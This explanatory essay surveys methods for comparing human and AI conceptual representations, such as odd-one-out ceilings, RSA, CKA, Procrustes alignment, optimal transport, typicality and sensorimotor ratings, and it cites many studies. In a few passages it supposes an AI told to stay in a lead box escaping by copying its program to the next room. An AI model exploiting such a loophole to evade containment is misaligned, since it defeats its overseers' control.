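People often disagree about the odd one out, so no model can match all of their answers. Suppose 25 people see the same three pictures, and 15 pick the abacus, 6 the beetle and 4 the bison. A model that gives one answer can match at most 15 of the 25, or 60%. The human ceiling is the average of this winning share over many triplets:

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_a \, p_t(a)$$

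Here $p_t(a)$ is the share of people who gave answer $a$ to triplet $t$, and $T$ is the number of triplets. Zheng and colleagues used 614 triplets with at least 20 answers each and got a ceiling of 67.3%. Their fitted dimensions predicted 63.7% of the answers. Random guessing gets 33.3%, so the dimensions closed about nine tenths of the gap between guessing and the ceiling.

A model can look better or worse depending on whether we score it on single choices or averages. On a harder set of 48 objects from different categories, its dimensions predicted only 59% of individual choices. But the similarities implied by those dimensions correlated at 0.90 with the similarities Zheng and colleagues calculated by pooling the choices.

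A model at the ceiling has learned the most common answer, which may not be any particular person's answer. Hebart and colleagues showed some participants the same triplet again after 16 to 20 others, and these participants repeated their answer about 86% of the time. This figure is probably a little too high, since people may have remembered what they picked. Even so, the gap between 86% and a ceiling of about 68% suggests that much of the disagreement is between people with stable but different views of what is similar. A system can therefore match "human concepts" on average and still misunderstand the person giving it instructions.

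### Comparing two tables of distances

The most common way to compare two whole systems is representational similarity analysis, or RSA. It has three steps:

1. Choose a set of items and record how each system represents each item.
2. Within each system, calculate the distance between every pair of items. With $n$ items there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs.
3. Correlate the two lists of distances.

*Representational geometry* explains that comparing distances between representations avoids the need to map brain cells to units in a network, which a direct comparison of their activity would require. The distances can even come from ratings or reaction times.

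Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend correlating the ranks of the distances and not their sizes, since one system may stretch large distances more than the other does. If $m$ is the number of pairs and $d$ is the difference between a pair's two ranks, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

Imagine that people and a model both judge how different four things are, with higher numbers for greater distance:

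| Pair | People | Model | People's rank | Model's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–trout | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| car–aeroplane | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| dog–car | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| dog–aeroplane | 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| trout–car | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| trout–aeroplane | 7 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 6, so $\rho$ = 1 − 36/210 = 0.83. Despite this high score, the model gives the human answer for only two of the four possible triplets. Given the dog, the trout and the aeroplane, people pick the aeroplane as the odd one out. The model picks the dog, perhaps because the trout and the aeroplane are both streamlined and have fins. Given the trout, the car and the aeroplane, people pick the trout and the model picks the car.

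The overall score is high because the main error affects only one of the six pairs. With 1,854 objects, an error like this would have almost no effect on the average. But if the model were told to protect animals, it might not protect the trout.

Other correlations give different results for the same table. Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how often the larger of two distances is the same in both lists, is 0.73. The ordinary correlation of the raw numbers is 0.67. The choice of correlation can change which model scores highest. In simulated data, Nili and colleagues found that two crude models, which only sorted items into categories, scored higher than the true model under Spearman's correlation, but the true model scored highest under a version of Kendall's that handles tied distances better.

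Four items are also far too few to rule out luck. A common test is to shuffle the names of the items in one table and count how often the score is at least as high as the original. Nili and colleagues' software requires at least 20 items for this. With four items there are only 24 ways to assign the names, and in the example, swapping "trout" and "car" in the model's table gives the same rank correlation as the correct names, 0.83.

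RSA has its own version of the human ceiling, which Nili and colleagues estimate as a range. They first correlate each person's table with the group's average table. The result is slightly too high because the average includes that person. Leaving that person out of the average gives a slightly low result, and the best possible score should lie between the two. If a model scores below this range, a better model could explain more. If it reaches the range, *Statistical inference on representational geometries* warns that more data could still reveal its faults.

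### Comparing the vectors

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is closely related to RSA. Put one system's vectors in a table $X$ with a row for each item, and the other's in a table $Y$ with the same items in the same order. Subtract the average from every column, then calculate $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$, which contain the dot product of every pair of rows. The score is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

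This measure is the cosine between two tables of similarities instead of two vectors, and it runs from 0 to 1. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) chose it for comparing networks because it stays the same if we rotate one system's vectors or multiply them all by the same number, but changes if we stretch them in only one direction. They proved that a measure unaffected by every such stretch would be useless for wide networks. If two networks have at least as many neurons as there are test items, and each network's vectors for those items are linearly independent, such a measure would give both the same score against any third network.

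Procrustes alignment takes its name from a bandit in Greek myth who stretched or cut his guests to fit a bed. It rotates, rescales and shifts one system's points until they lie as close as possible to the other's, then measures what is left over:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_{s,Q,t} \sum_i \lVert x_i - (s\,Q\,y_i + t) \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two vectors for item $i$, $\bar{x}$ is the average of the $x_i$, $Q$ is the rotation (which may include a reflection), $s$ is the change of scale and $t$ is the shift. A perfect fit gives 1.

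Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, used Procrustes alignment to compare 77 language models with people. They asked each model 35,000 questions about 128 of the THINGS objects, such as which of two items was more similar to a third. From the answers they fitted a vector of 30 numbers for each object, then aligned these vectors with the human ones. They used the models' answers rather than their internal states because nobody has a general way to find which part of a model holds its knowledge of concepts, and because people had taken much the same test.

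*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) uses the model's internal states. It calculates which two of three items have the most similar vectors and counts the third as the model's odd one out. This approach and one based on the model's answers could give different results for the same model, since a model may represent a distinction internally without using it when it answers.

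CKA and Procrustes alignment can also disagree. Suppose a set of berries varies a lot in size (a variance of 10) and much less in how poisonous they are (a variance of 1), and that the two are unrelated. One system represents both qualities, and another represents only size. Their Procrustes $R^2$ is 10/(10 + 1) = 0.91. Their CKA is

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{10^2 + 1^2}} = 0.995$$

CKA is higher because it squares the variances, so the largest differences between items dominate the score. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives this emphasis mathematically and confirms it in experiments. Even with an almost perfect CKA, this system could give dangerous advice about which berries to eat.

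### Testing one system's classifier on another

To compare AI systems with brain scans, Sotala suggested using cross-classification, a method from neuroscience. Suppose we want to know whether seeing a banana and touching one have anything in common in the brain. We scan people while they look at apples and bananas, and train a classifier to tell from the scans which fruit they are seeing. Then we scan people while they touch the fruit and apply the same classifier without further training. If it does better than chance, the two kinds of brain activity share something that separates bananas from apples.

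In 2011, Svetlana Shinkareva and colleagues trained a classifier on the brain activity of all but one participant as they read words for tools and dwellings, then tested it on the remaining participant, who was looking at line drawings of tools and dwellings. The classifier reliably told tools from dwellings for 8 of the 12 participants. Sotala took this as a sign that people from similar backgrounds have fairly similar concepts.

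An AI is harder to test than another person, because a classifier for brain scans can't read a model's vectors. Researchers first have to find a translation $T$ from the model's space to the brain's, for instance with Procrustes alignment. If $f$ is the classifier trained on brains, $y_i$ the model's vector for item $i$ and $c_i$ the correct category, the score over $m$ items is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[f(T y_i) = c_i\right]$$

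where the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The items used to find $T$ must be different from those in the test, or else the translation could produce the match by itself. A pass is also weak evidence of a shared concept, because a classifier could separate tools from dwellings by size alone. But unlike an overall correlation, this method tests a particular boundary. Researchers could train the classifier on clear cases of leaving a box and staying in it, and then test borderline ones.

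### Matching without labels

In all of these methods, the researchers say which of the model's vectors is the dog and which is the trout. A stricter test is to remove the names and see whether the relationships alone are enough to match the items up. One method for this is Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport. Let $D_{ik}$ be the distance between items $i$ and $k$ for people, and $D'_{jl}$ the distance between items $j$ and $l$ for the model. The computer looks for the matching $\Gamma$ that minimises

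$$\sum_{i,k}\sum_{j,l} \left(D_{ik} - D'_{jl}\right)^2 \Gamma_{ij}\,\Gamma_{kl}$$

where $\Gamma_{ij}$ is the share of human item $i$ that it matches with model item $j$, and every item has the same total share. The sum is large if two items that are close together for people correspond to two that are far apart for the model. Finding the best matching is difficult, so researchers usually run the search from many starting points. Afterwards they put the names back and count how many items ended up with their own counterparts.

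Genji Kawakita, Masafumi Oizumi and colleagues applied this to similarity judgments of 93 colours and found that the judgments of people with typical colour vision matched GPT-4's well. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because in the trout example a wrong assignment of names fit as well as the right one.

However, the method fails if the relationships are too regular. For example, suppose six hues are evenly spaced around a circle: red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta. If we match each hue with the next one along, every distance stays the same, because red and yellow are neighbours and so are yellow and green. The circle has six rotations, and flipping it over gives six more matchings, so twelve matchings preserve every distance but only one is correct.

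Putting the names back doesn't always reveal the problem. A robot's colour words could all be shifted by one place, so that it uses "red" for yellow things, "yellow" for green things and "magenta" for red things. Its table of distances between colour words would still be identical to ours, so its RSA score would be a perfect 1.

As with the dictionaries, grounding a few words in the senses would fix this, if they are the right words. If we show the robot a tomato and tell it that the tomato is red, only two of the twelve matchings remain, the correct one and its mirror image. Showing it a banana labelled "yellow" then leaves only the correct one. A cyan object would not have helped as the second example, because cyan is opposite red on the circle and stays in place when we flip the circle around red.

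Real colours are less regular than this circle. For example, the most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue. Irregularities like this make it possible to match the colours without using their names. But this matches only the colours' positions, which blind people can also learn from language.

### High scores for the wrong reasons

Two systems can have similar tables of distances even though they represent entirely different features. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, imagine one system that represents only the shape of objects and another that represents only their shininess. Balloons and light bulbs are alike in both respects, and dogs differ from them in both. The two systems would therefore have a high RSA score on pictures of these objects. Dujmović and colleagues call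 this a mimic effect.

They then produced the effect in real networks. They trained one image classifier on ordinary photographs and others on photographs with one added pixel that revealed the category. In one version, they placed the pixels so that the distances between them mirrored the distances between categories in the ordinary network. The resulting network relied entirely on the pixel and did little better than guessing without it. On pictures with the pixel, its RSA score with the ordinary network was almost as high as the score between two ordinary networks.

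In a similar experiment, a network that relied on a small patch matched activity in a monkey's visual cortex as well as an ordinary network did. The researchers had chosen the positions to copy the same table they were testing against, so these results are less surprising than they sound. To answer this objection, they ran another experiment in which they placed the pixels using only the obvious hierarchy of the categories. Pixels for living things were closer to one another than to those for non-living things, and pixels for faces were closer to one another than to those for bodies. The resulting network matched human brain activity as well as an ordinary network did. When they placed the pixels at random, the score fell.

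Dujmović and colleagues did not find a hidden giveaway of this kind behind any published score, and they acknowledge that one would be difficult to find. But the experiment with the hierarchy suggests that we should expect the scores to be somewhat inflated. Dogs and cats are closer to each other in shape, colour and texture than either is to a ship, so a system that used any one of these features would get part of the human table right.

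*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports a related problem that occurs without planted pixels. Its networks learned to output two features of their input, and some features were harder than others. How strongly the networks represented particular features heavily skewed their RSA scores, which should have been highest between networks with the same two tasks.

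Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who helped to develop RSA, and Jörn Diedrichsen have replied to part of this criticism. They point out that two brain areas can spread the same information over their cells in different ways. Other areas that use this information may only need the distances, so it makes sense to disregard how the information is spread over the cells. Dujmović and colleagues agree with this but object to disregarding which features of the world the system responds to.

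Someone could also argue that a concept is its relations to other concepts, much as Piantadosi and Hill do for large parts of meaning. On that view, the system that represents shape and the one that represents shine would have the same concepts. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the similarity depends on which pictures are used. If we add a shiny dog and a matt balloon, the two tables no longer match. This seems right, so anyone who defines concepts by their relations should test those relations on a much wider range of cases than the usual photographs.

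*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports more encouraging results. As the similarity between two networks' representations approached 1, so did the chance that they performed almost equally well, though networks with quite different representations often performed equally well too. These results are compatible with the pixel experiments, where the networks also performed alike on pictures that contained the pixel. Those networks performed differently on pictures without it, so even a similarity score near 1 doesn't guarantee that two networks will perform alike on unfamiliar inputs.

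### Conflicts between measures

What counts as a good similarity score depends on the measure and the dataset. Cloos and colleagues showed this by gradually adjusting random noise until it scored highly against recordings from monkeys' brains. Along the way, they checked whether a decoder could recover from it what the monkey had been seeing or doing. For one set of recordings, the adjusted noise contained most of this information at an angular Procrustes score of 0.5, but for another it did so only above 0.8. In the second set, the adjusted noise scored close to 1 on CKA but never contained as much of this information as the real recordings. The measures also disagreed about which of several networks was most like the brain.

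Studdiford and colleagues, however, found that RSA and CKA agreed closely with Procrustes alignment across their language models. This may be because they compared short vectors fitted to choices, which contain much less detail than raw brain recordings. The choice of measure may matter less than Cloos and colleagues' results suggest, at least for broad comparisons of how models sort everyday objects.

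Systems that work equally well can also have different tables. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives the example of four artificial neurons that encode a direction on a circle, each responding to half of it. The neurons are tested with four evenly spaced directions. If the neurons' preferred directions line up with these, all four test directions have a similarity of zero to one another, and the table doesn't show that they lie on a circle. If the neurons' preferred directions are turned by 45 degrees, neighbouring test directions have a similarity of 0.5 and opposite ones stay at zero. A simple decoder can recover the direction perfectly in both cases, so a low RSA score doesn't prove that two systems have different information.

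Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, found the opposite problem in networks that read handwritten digits. When they changed how the neurons were organised, the networks differed in how well they handled unfamiliar inputs, but their RSA, CKA and Procrustes scores stayed the same. The researchers recommend also using the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, here to compare how the neurons themselves are organised.

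According to *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026), CKA needs more samples than measures that don't adjust for overall scale, and adjusting for scale can make it harder to rank several brains and models by similarity. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) lists several ways of calculating CKA under the same name, so it also helps to say which one was used. Cloos and colleagues have collected about 100 similarity measures from 14 software packages so that researchers can run the same ones.

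Dujmović and colleagues think RSA is most useful for testing specific hypotheses. A researcher could build one table on the assumption that a system sorts objects by shape and another on the assumption that it sorts them by shine, then see which fits better. This works only if the test includes objects for which the two tables differ. For the lead box, one such case would be copying the program to the next room.

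## Do models relate concepts to one another as people do?

The best-known relationship in a language system is the one between "king" and "queen". In 1973 the psychologists David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson proposed a geometric way to solve such analogies: if A is to B as C is to D, then D should lie near B − A + C, the fourth corner of a parallelogram. Forty years later, programs such as word2vec learned word vectors from text, and woman − man + king landed near "queen". *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) recounts two reasons this was less impressive than it looked. The word nearest to the calculated point was often one of the three in the question, so the programs found "queen" only because their designers had ruled out "king". Many answers could also be predicted from the general similarity between words,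 without using the relation.

In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Lukas Muttenthaler, Simon Kornblith and colleagues tested which properties of an image network predict its agreement with human odd-one-out choices. Accuracy at labelling photographs barely predicted agreement, with a correlation of 0.10. Making a network larger or changing its architecture didn't improve agreement, but changing its training data or objective did. The best networks had learned from captioned photographs or from a huge, varied set of labelled ones. Even after the researchers fitted an adjustment to human choices, these networks matched only 60 to 61.5% of the choices, against a ceiling of 67.2%. They did well on food and animals and worse on sports equipment and royal objects. The captioned training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images with little difference in the result, so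 the researchers doubted that more data would close the gap.

### The 66-dimension comparison

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the odd-one-out task to language models in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. They collected 4.7 million choices among the 1,854 THINGS objects from a text-only model and a multimodal one, which also accepts images. The models were ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, according to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026). The researchers then fitted a vector of 66 numbers to each object, using the method that had produced 66 dimensions from people's choices.

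The models' dimensions were mostly easy to interpret. Some were categories, such as "animal-related", and others were visual features, such as "fine-grained pattern". The models grouped similar objects much as people do. The vectors corresponded well to activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025) reported that, of the two kinds of model, the multimodal one agreed better with people's choices. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' representations of objects share fundamental similarities with human ones but are not identical to them.

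The matching number of dimensions is weak evidence for this. The number depends partly on the amount of data, as the fits to human choices showed, and the fitting method favours readable dimensions whether people or models make the choices. The similarities between the models' dimensions and people's in content, and between their groups of objects, are stronger evidence. The advantage of the multimodal model is hard to interpret because the two models come from different companies and differ in much more than whether they can use pictures. Both models are also several generations old.

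The human dimensions suggest where a text-only model might have trouble. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists many that people often write about, such as food, animals, transport and weapons, but it also lists white, red, black, orange, tubular, spherical and "coarse pattern". People rarely write that an object is tubular, though they notice it at once in a photograph.

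### Concepts from descriptions

Ningyu Xu, Menghan Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They used LLaMA3-70B, an open model from 2024, in the version trained only to predict text. A single word can stand for several concepts, as "bat" does for an animal and a piece of sports equipment, so the researchers used a dictionary in reverse. They showed the model some descriptions, each followed by the right word, and then a new description without its word. "Earth's natural satellite" and "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" should both lead to "moon". The researchers took the internal state that the model formed from the new description as its representation of the concept.

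The model produced the exact word 79.5% of the time when given one example and 89.5% of the time when given 24. The researchers also tried to mislead it by including the description they were about to test, paired with a nonsense label. When this was the only example, the model copied the nonsense label. As they added correct examples of other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word instead, so it was doing more than copying the label paired with a description.

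The odd-one-out results were weaker. The similarities between the model's representations predicted 52.4% of human choices, a little over half of the way from guessing to the ceiling of 67.7%. FastText, an older system with one fixed vector for each word, predicted 43.5%, about 30% of the way.

The model did worst where people had relied mainly on colour or texture. Xu and colleagues also tried to predict the human dimensions from the model's representations, and their predictions were worst for colour, followed by texture and shape. Some of these errors were unavoidable because people had judged photographs while the model had only descriptions, and a description of a mug need not give the colour of the mug in the picture. But the result also resembles the gap in what people blind from birth know about the colours of particular things. Similarly, in brain scans, the model's representations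 predicted activity well in the visual areas that deal with whole objects, but the dimensions fitted to human choices explained more of the activity in the areas that process an image first.

The model captured other relationships much better. When the researchers assigned each object to the category whose average representation was nearest, the result matched the human category 90.6% of the time, compared with 77.9% for FastText. As in people's judgments, human body parts were closer to man-made objects than other animals were. The model's representations also ranked things along scales, such as animals by speed or size. Across 52 combinations of a category and a scale, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.82. The weakest correlation was for how old items of clothing are.

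A model can therefore have good information about objects and still choose a different odd one out than people do, because it weights that information differently. Muttenthaler and colleagues improved the image networks by reweighting their representations to fit human choices. Reweighting might also help LLaMA3-70B, though it would be less likely to work if the model lacks information about colour than if it has that information but gives it too little weight.

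### What makes language models more human-like

Studdiford and colleagues compared 77 open language models to find what the more human-like ones have in common. The models came from families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and had from 100 million to 42 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The strongest predictor of a human-like arrangement of the 128 test objects was instruction tuning, in which developers train a model to follow requests after it has learned to predict text. Larger models and those trained on more data were also more human-like on average. But once the researchers took the other features into account, overall size no longer mattered much, while the width of a model's internal layers and the length of text it could handle still mattered.

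Instruction tuning may have made the models appear more human-like both by changing how they organise concepts and by making them better at answering the questions used to measure that organisation. The researchers noticed that tuning drew items of the same category closer together, which suggests a real change in organisation. But some of the apparent strangeness of models without tuning could be noise in their answers. The models' scores on a test of following instructions correlated with human-likeness at 0.68, as we would expect if answering ability played a part. Xu and colleagues avoided the problem by reading internal states, and they found a good deal of human-like structure in a model with no instruction tuning.

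Training on images gave no advantage, and after adjusting for other features it predicted a slightly worse match with people. This seems to contradict the result for Gemini Pro Vision, but Studdiford and colleagues asked every question in words, so the multimodal models saw no pictures, and the sample included few such models. Training on images might not improve how a model handles the word "lemon", even if showing the model a picture of a lemon does.

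The researchers also tested GPT-5.4, a much newer model. Several open models with far lower scores on a standard reasoning test were more human-like than GPT-5.4, and FastText did surprisingly well for its size. More capable models therefore don't always have more human-like concepts. All of this evidence is correlational, since nobody trained models that differed in only one feature. But the main results held when the researchers replaced the objects with 213 words for emotions, so these results aren't limited to things that people can photograph.

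A single score for each model can hide large differences between kinds of meaning. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) asked 20 Mandarin speakers and five models to rate 766 nouns and verbs on ten scales, including space, time, causality, emotion, animacy (roughly, how far a word suggests a living thing) and "socialness". The models were GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-v3, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The larger models' ratings agreed better with people's on eight of the scales, but size made no clear difference on emotion and animacy.

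A flat trend alone wouldn't prove that models are bad at emotion, because even the smallest might already have agreed well with people. Hong and colleagues also had evidence from the brain activity of one person telling eight stories and of 22 people who then listened to them. They tested how well human and model ratings of the words explained the link between the speaker's activity and the listeners'. The two sets of ratings did about equally well overall, but the individual scales contributed in different patterns. Emotion had the least overlap with the human results, and larger models were no better. Animacy and socialness also differed noticeably.

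The evidence about size is weaker than the evidence about these differences. OpenAI has not published the sizes of its models, so the researchers ordered the five by outside estimates. Much of the trend in the ratings also came from GPT-3.5 doing worse than the other four. Still, the results fit the proposal that people learn abstract words partly through feelings and social life. The results also matter for safety, because "harm" and "consent" involve living things, their feelings and their relations with one another.

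### Analogies beyond king and queen

An analogy tests one specific relationship instead of the many that a similarity judgment combines. Liu and colleagues gave six models 846 unfinished analogies that people had completed in an earlier study, such as "beggar is to poverty as child is to …". They averaged the word vectors of each group's answers, weighting common answers more heavily, and compared the averages using cosine similarity. Two random halves of the human answers had a similarity of 0.898. GPT-5-mini was closest to people at 0.825, followed by o4-mini at 0.824. The four open models, from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma families, ranged from 0.781 to 0.817.

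These numbers measure the similarity between the answers' vectors, not the percentage of answers that agree. Any sensible answers to the same question will have fairly similar vectors, so the gap between 0.825 and 0.898 is more informative than the distance from 1. The similarity between people's and models' answers varied a lot with the relationship. They gave nearly the same answers for opposites, such as black and white, and for kinds of things, such as flower and tulip. They differed most on how a thing relates to its state, a time to something associated with it, and a representation to what it represents.

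Some of these differences came from reading the analogy in different ways. For "diary is to person as biography is to …", people tended to answer "author" and models "subject". A diary is both written by a person and about that person, so both answers are reasonable. For "infancy is to cradle as childhood is to …", people named other places to sleep, such as a bed, while models named places to play. None of these answers is a mistake, but a system that used one reading would still give the wrong result to someone who had the other in mind.

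When 390 people rated how well each answer preserved the relationship, they also gave the models' answers slightly higher scores. GPT-5-mini's advantage was 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, mostly because some people had given weak answers. The most common answer made up 64% of human responses and 85% of the models' responses, and when Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, no model did significantly better than people overall. A model can therefore get a lower similarity score because its answers are more consistent than people's, which isn't much of a fault. Some of the open models' consistency was due to the researchers' settings, which cut off the least likely answers.

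The old parallelogram model of analogy, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen", describes good analogies fairly well. Answers closer to its prediction in a standard set of word vectors got higher ratings, whether people or models had produced them. But the open models' own internal vectors predicted the ratings less well than the standard vectors did. So there is little sign that modern models find "queen" by adding and subtracting vectors, even though their answers look as if they do.

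### Broader and narrower categories

People also arrange concepts in levels, from schnauzer to dog to animal. A model could capture which things are similar without capturing these levels, and *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* found that image models don't capture all of them. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang et al., 2024) introduced a way to check for these levels using a model's mistakes. The method starts with a tree of categories written by people, then adds up the model's probabilities for narrow classes to get probabilities for broader categories. If the model's uncertainty mostly disappears higher up the tree, the uncertainty was between classes that people also group together.

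They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one option and grows as it spreads out:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

The score, called abstraction match, is the entropy over the narrow classes minus the entropy over the broader categories, averaged over many inputs. Here are three invented cases with the same split of 60%, 20% and 20%, using categories from CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images:

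| Classes | Broader categories | Entropy before | Entropy after | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oak, maple, pine | trees | 1.37 | 0 | 1.37 |
| shark, whale, dolphin | fish (60%), aquatic mammals (40%) | 1.37 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| elephant, mushroom, bottle | three different ones | 1.37 | 1.37 | 0 |

In the first case, the classifier has recognised a tree. In the last, it may have grouped things by a quality that people would ignore here, such as being grey.

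Boggust and colleagues tested ResNet20, a small image classifier that labelled 67.7% of the CIFAR-100 images correctly. In nearly half of all its decisions, the model concentrated its probability on one class or one broader category, but it did so in only 18% of its mistakes. In about half of its mistakes, it spread the probability across at least four separate concepts. Grouping babies, boys, girls, men and women as "people" removed 74% of the model's uncertainty about images of them.

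A poor score can result from the tree rather than the model. Every broader category in CIFAR-100 has exactly five members, so its makers had to split vehicles into two groups more or less arbitrarily. The tree also separates sharks from whales because of biological differences that hardly show in a tiny picture. A classifier that groups sharks with whales has a visual concept that many people would recognise, though zoologists would not accept it.

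For language, the researchers tested five models from the BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 families using WordNet, a large dictionary that arranges English words from general to specific. The models had to fill in a missing word, such as somebody's occupation. In one case the right answer was "composer", and the model guessed another occupation but put all of its probability on kinds of artist. An ordinary test would mark this wrong. A language researcher who tried the method suggested that a model could use it to answer at the most specific level it is confident about, which here would be "artist". Other confusions made less sense. For example, models often split their probability between "lawyer" and "painter".

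These models are all from 2019 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The method would still work on any model that gives probabilities for its possible answers.

A third test involved no model. Four medical coding specialists examined hospital records that researchers use to train AI systems. Hospital staff had labelled patients' illnesses in these records with codes from the World Health Organization's hierarchy. Staff did not always use the codes in a way that matched the official hierarchy, and the organisation has since corrected some of the problems the specialists noticed. A model trained on these records could learn to use the codes as staff do and still fail a test based on the official hierarchy.

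### Categories without typical members

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested whether models, like people, treat some members of a category as better examples than others. They used Rosch's original typicality data and other ratings from the 1970s, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. The study included more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters, among them Llama, Gemma, Qwen and the much older BERT.

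Researchers first used k-means, a standard clustering program, to sort each model's word vectors into groups without giving it the human categories. They scored how well the groups matched those categories, from 0 (chance) to 1 (a perfect match). The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer, and BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60. This test is harder than the one on which LLaMA3-70B got 90.6%, because there the categories were supplied and each object only had to be placed in one. Broad categories also appear early in training. OLMo-7B, whose developers saved copies throughout training, reached most of its final agreement with people after a small part of the training.

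The models captured typicality much less well. If a model's vectors reflected typicality, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For most models, the correlation between an item's closeness to its category name and human typicality ratings was below 0.2, though BERT reached 0.38. The layers that separated categories best were usually worse at ranking the items in each category by typicality.

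Shani and colleagues explain this as a difference in how models and people trade detail for economy. They score a set of categories by

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta \cdot \text{(average squared distance from the centre of the category)}$$

where a lower score is better and $\beta$ sets how much the second part counts. The first part, $I(X;C)$, is the number of bits that knowing an item's category tells you about which item it is. For example, picking out one of eight animals takes 3 bits. If they form two groups of four, knowing the group leaves 2 bits, so $I(X;C)$ is 1. Groups from the models' vectors scored better than human categories. The researchers conclude that models compress information aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" concepts because these are more useful for flexible reasoning.

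This conclusion seems too strong. K-means forms groups whose members lie close to their centre, which is what the second part of the score measures. Nobody chose the human categories that way, so the models' groups had an advantage. The result shows that human categories are not the most compact ones available, but it doesn't show that people and models pursue different goals.

The typicality result is better evidence, but it may apply more to the vectors tested than to the models as a whole. The main test used single-word vectors taken before the model had processed any context. LLaMA3-70B's representations, which came from full descriptions, ranked animals by speed and size quite accurately, so graded differences can persist in a model's later processing. Shani and colleagues also could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, because their method needs the internal vectors. Researchers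 could ask those models how typical a bird the penguin is, but a good answer would not show whether the models use typicality when they apply the concept of a bird.

In these studies, models best learn the relationships that people put into words: what kind of thing something is, what its opposite is, and whether it is faster or larger than something else. Models that learn only from text capture colour and texture less well, and larger models are not clearly better at emotion and animacy. Whether models capture typicality depends on where in the model researchers look. Typicality matters for a rule like the one about the lead box. Broad categories are enough to recognise an obvious escape, but copying a program to the next room is an atypical case of leaving, and none of these studies tested a concept like "leave" on such cases.

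## Do models contain the primitives of human concepts?

Models relate many concepts to one another much as people do, but two systems can relate concepts in the same way and still build them from different elements. To look for shared elements, researchers ask models to rate how strongly a word's meaning involves each sense, feeling or movement, and they search inside networks for units that correspond to basic human concepts.

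### Ratings by sense and body part

To judge a model's answers, researchers can compare them with sensorimotor norms, which psychologists compile by averaging people's ratings of how strongly they experience a word's meaning through each sense and body part. *Words that make SENSE* (Gupta, Mintz and Thomason, 2026) describes the Lancaster norms, which contain ratings of 39,707 English words by 3,500 people. The ratings cover six senses and five parts of the body. The sixth sense is interoception, the perception of what is happening inside the body, including the physical side of emotions.

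Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, collected similar ratings for Mandarin, on a scale from 0 to 5. Each survey included two extra words to catch careless participants, such as "chilli pepper", which anyone paying attention should rate higher for taste than for hearing. Vision got the highest average rating for 47% of the words and interoception for 39%, while no other sense or body part led for more than 7%. A list of primitives limited to the five outward senses would therefore omit the strongest bodily association of more than a third of these words.

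*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Qihui Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. The ratings covered the 11 Lancaster scales and seven others that aren't tied to a particular sense or movement, including how pleasant, exciting or large a thing is. (Ningyu Xu, who led the earlier study on concepts from descriptions, is a different researcher.)

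People disagree in their ratings, so the researchers measured how closely pairs of people agreed and then how closely each model agreed with each person. They counted the cases with no statistical evidence that the model was further from people than people were from one another:

| Type of scale | Number of scales | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not about a sense or movement | 7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 16 of 28 |
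| Senses | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 24 |
| Movements of body parts | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 20 |

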